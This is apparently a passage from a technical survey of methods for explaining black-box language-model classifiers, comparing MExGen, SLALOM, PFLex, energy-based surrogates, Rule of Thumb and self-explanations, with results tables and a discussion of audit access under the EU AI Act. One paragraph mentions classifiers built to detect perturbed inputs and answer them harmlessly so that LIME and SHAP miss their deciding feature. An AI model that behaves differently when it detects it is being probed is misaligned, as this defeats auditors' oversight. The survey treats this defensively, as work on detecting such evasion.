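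MExGen was designed for models that write summaries or answer questions, so it has to turn a written reply into a number. If the API returns log probabilities, MExGen averages those of the original reply's tokens, which for a one-word label is the log probability of that label. If the API returns only text, it measures how similar each new reply is to the original. For a one-word label, this adds little to checking whether the label is the same.

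Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by altering the top-ranked pieces, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. These are the results for summaries of news articles from two datasets, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, the standard version of SHAP for text, had at least as many queries as MExGen's version of LIME.

| Model and dataset | Output used | MExGen's LIME | One piece at a time | PartitionSHAP |
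|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, XSUM | Log probabilities | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| DistilBART, CNN/Daily Mail | Log probabilities | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, XSUM | Text | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail | Text | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

MExGen's lead over PartitionSHAP is much larger with log probabilities than with text. With log probabilities, altering one piece at a time did nearly as well as the LIME version, but with text it was the worst of the three. Small effects may show up in log probabilities but not in text, although the two models also differ greatly in size, which could explain some of the difference.

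In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people judged the text-similarity explanations to be faithful than those based on log probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that explanations may sometimes be no worse when only text is available. But they acknowledge that the survey measured impressions. In their automatic tests, log probabilities produced the explanations that did best across different measures, and they recommend using log probabilities whenever an API provides them.

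The study did not use the method to explain a classifier, and two of the method's features could cause problems in that setting. First, it may never split a sentence that contains evidence in both directions, such as "A slow start, but not bad at all", because the sentence as a whole may score near zero. Second, it alters only a few pieces, which keeps the texts close to the original. This helps when a model handles fragments poorly, but it is a problem when an API returns only labels. If a review stays "positive" whichever two sentences are removed, every sentence scores zero.

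SLALOM, the surrogate that gives each token a value and an importance, in theory needs only 239 queries for a review with 120 distinct tokens. Leemann and colleagues also applied it to GPT-4o, but only as a proof of concept. Their evidence is stronger for large models whose weights were available. SLALOM's scores identified the words people had marked in Yelp reviews about as well for BLOOM, which has 7 billion parameters, as for BERT-sized models.

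SLALOM needs log odds, so an API that returns only labels would again require repeated sampling. A prompted model also doesn't quite fit the formula. Measuring a token's value requires a text with no other tokens, but a prompt always contains the instruction, and the model attends to those tokens too.

### Training an explainer in advance

Another approach is to do the querying once, to train a second network that produces explanations. In *PFLex*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva trained such a network to imitate LIME. They ran LIME on about 1,000 texts per class for two fine-tuned BERT classifiers, one for emotions in tweets and one for signs of depression in Reddit posts. Their network takes BERT's vectors for a word and for the start marker, applies the same transformation to both, and uses the cosine similarity of the results as the word's score.

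PFLex took 0.55 seconds to explain a 30-word text, against 41 seconds for LIME. Its scores were more than 90% similar to LIME's for the top tenth of the words, but only about 60% similar for all words. Removing the top-ranked word from each tweet reduced the emotion classifier's accuracy from 93% to 20% when LIME ranked the words, and to 34% when PFLex did. PFLex therefore loses some of LIME's quality, and any mistakes LIME makes become part of PFLex's training data. PFLex also reads vectors from inside BERT, so as described it can't explain a model behind an API. Vectors from a different, open encoder might replace them, but the paper doesn't test this.

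In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by training two networks on prompts and written replies alone. The first learns to score how well a prompt and a reply fit together by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones, such as part of one prompt paired with part of the reply to another. The second learns to choose a few sentences of the prompt that fit a given sentence of the reply, so that the rest of the prompt fits it badly.

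Training the explainer takes 20,000 queries to the language model, and explanations after that take none. The version of LIME used for comparison takes 1,000 queries per prompt, so the trained explainer uses fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. With LIME's default of 5,000 queries per prompt, it would use fewer when there are more than four.

To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues gave two open models lists of facts about a person and had them write biographies. Each method then chose the facts responsible for one sentence of each biography. The researchers ran the model again, once with only the chosen facts and once with only the others, and measured how well each new biography preserved the sentence. The table shows the first result minus the second, so higher is better. "Entailment" uses a separate model to check whether the new text implies the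 sentence, and "similarity" compares the sentence with the closest one in the new text.

| Who or what chose the facts | Llama, entailment | Gemma, entailment | Llama, similarity | Gemma, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME on text outputs | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| The model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
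| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

The trained explainer did almost as well as LIME on entailment, which Rezaee and colleagues regard as the best measure, but much worse on similarity. Matching words between the facts and the sentence also did well on similarity, because a biography repeats the facts it is based on.

A label such as "positive" repeats nothing, so the method would lose this help with a classifier. The training would also work less well. If half of all reviews are positive, a "positive" borrowed from another review is often correct for this one too, so many of the "mismatched" pairs that the first network learns from would actually match. Rezaee and colleagues didn't test classification, and the two models in their faithfulness tests both have open weights. For GPT-4o mini, which is available only through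 an API, they checked only whether the explainer agreed with the choices of other language models. They also note that each explainer is specific to one task.

### Explaining from predictions already made

Rawal and colleagues go further and send no additional queries at all. Their method, Rule of Thumb, takes texts that the classifier has already labelled and fits one additive model to all of them:

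probability of "positive" ≈ σ(G + Σ_j (a · x_j + b))

Here σ converts log odds into a probability, G is a constant, and x_j is the vector that an open encoder such as BERT computes for token j. The score of token j is a · x_j + b, where the weights a and b are the same for all tokens. The word "bad" can have a different score in "not bad" than on its own, because the encoder's vectors depend on the context. The training procedure hides tokens at random so that the sum gives a reasonable guess from any part of a text.

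They used GPT-4.1-nano to label 1,600 film reviews and compared the scores with passages that people had marked. The AUC was 0.72, against 0.50 for random scores. On 101 Indian court cases, with a fine-tuned classifier that they could query freely, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. These figures measure plausibility, and Rawal and colleagues point out that agreement with annotators doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The court-case results also cover only correct predictions.

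They call a comparison with LIME and SHAP on the film reviews infeasible because of the number of calls. This is true of LIME on the whole dataset, which would take 8 million calls. But SHAP makes 500 calls per text by default, so explaining 100 of the reviews would have taken only 50,000.

Unlike LIME, Rule of Thumb finds words that help to predict the classifier's label, whether or not the classifier uses them. If favourable reviews often mention popcorn, "popcorn" can get a positive score even if deleting it would never change the label. In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano select candidates for an IT job from summaries of their CVs. They added race, gender and political orientation to the data for the explanation, although the model hadn't received them in that form. All three turned out to be unimportant. A high score for any of them would have been a good reason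 to investigate the selection for bias, but not evidence that the model had used it.

Relying on ordinary texts does protect against a provider that detects altered inputs and gives them harmless answers while treating real ones differently. In ten experiments with classifiers built to do this on tables of personal data, LIME and SHAP almost never ranked the deciding feature first. Rule of Thumb did so more than 89% of the time in every experiment.

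Rule of Thumb could also help auditors who can't query the system themselves. A common workaround is to train a copy of the system on its published outputs and explain the copy. Rawal and colleagues did this for Amazon's product rankings and found that copies with nearly equal accuracy, between 69% and 72%, produced different SHAP explanations. They present Rule of Thumb as free of this problem, but it is also a model fitted to the same outputs, so a different encoder or a more complex formula could change its scores too.

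They argue that EU law makes such a method necessary. On their reading of Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that supervise products on the market can obtain the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system. They can get its source code only in limited circumstances, for example if other tests have proved insufficient, and normally have no right to run new inputs through the model. For general-purpose models, Article 92 can give the EU's AI Office access through an API or to the source code. (The paper's main text and its appendix assign the powers in Article 74 to different paragraphs, so the Act itself is the safer reference.)

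If this reading is right, a regulator often couldn't use LIME. The datasets alone aren't enough for Rule of Thumb either, because they contain the labels the developer wanted the system to learn, and a model fitted to those would explain the labels rather than the system. A regulator also needs the predictions the system made.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also generate an explanation of its own prediction in a single query. The explanation will nearly always be plausible, because the model was trained to write plausible text. But Hong and Roth found that such explanations hardly improved people's predictions of GPT-4's answers.

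The biography experiment tested faithfulness directly by asking each model to score the facts behind its own sentence. On entailment, Llama's choices were only about half as good as LIME's, and worse than those Gemini made for it without access to its internal workings. Gemma's choices for itself were the best in the column. The paper says the trained explainer did better than the models' own explanations, but its figures show this only for Llama. On similarity, both models' choices scored below zero, meaning the facts they left out preserved the sentence better than the facts they picked.

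A model's explanations of its own predictions can be better than LIME's or much worse, depending on the model and the measure, and a user can't tell which from reading them. They are more useful as suggestions to test. If an explanation attributes the label to "slow start", an investigator can delete those words and query the model again. This takes one more call if the API returns log probabilities. If labels have to be sampled, it takes about 300 calls for an effect as small as 0.1, which is still far fewer than LIME needs. The test can confirm that the words mattered, but it won't reveal important words that the explanation left out.

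### Audits with and without the weights

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that an investigator who can send enough queries may lose little by not having the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patients, planted a relationship in most of them, and had GPT-6 Astra work out what each network computed. When it could run code, it identified the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well whether the code could read the weights or only request predictions. When it had the weights in its prompt but couldn't run code, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the same researchers used real data from a stroke trial and planted a flaw in 24 models. Through queries alone, GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in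 69 of 72 runs, while a script written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24. Many of GPT-6 Astra's other reports were unreliable, and 60% of all those that could be checked failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but very small. On the two networks for which the researchers also supplied the weights, its descriptions were hardly more accurate with them (an R² of 0.951 against 0.947). Both studies used tabular data with at most 25 inputs, and a program can vary these one at a time and still describe a possible patient. But a review has hundreds of words, and removing a few often leaves text that nobody would write.
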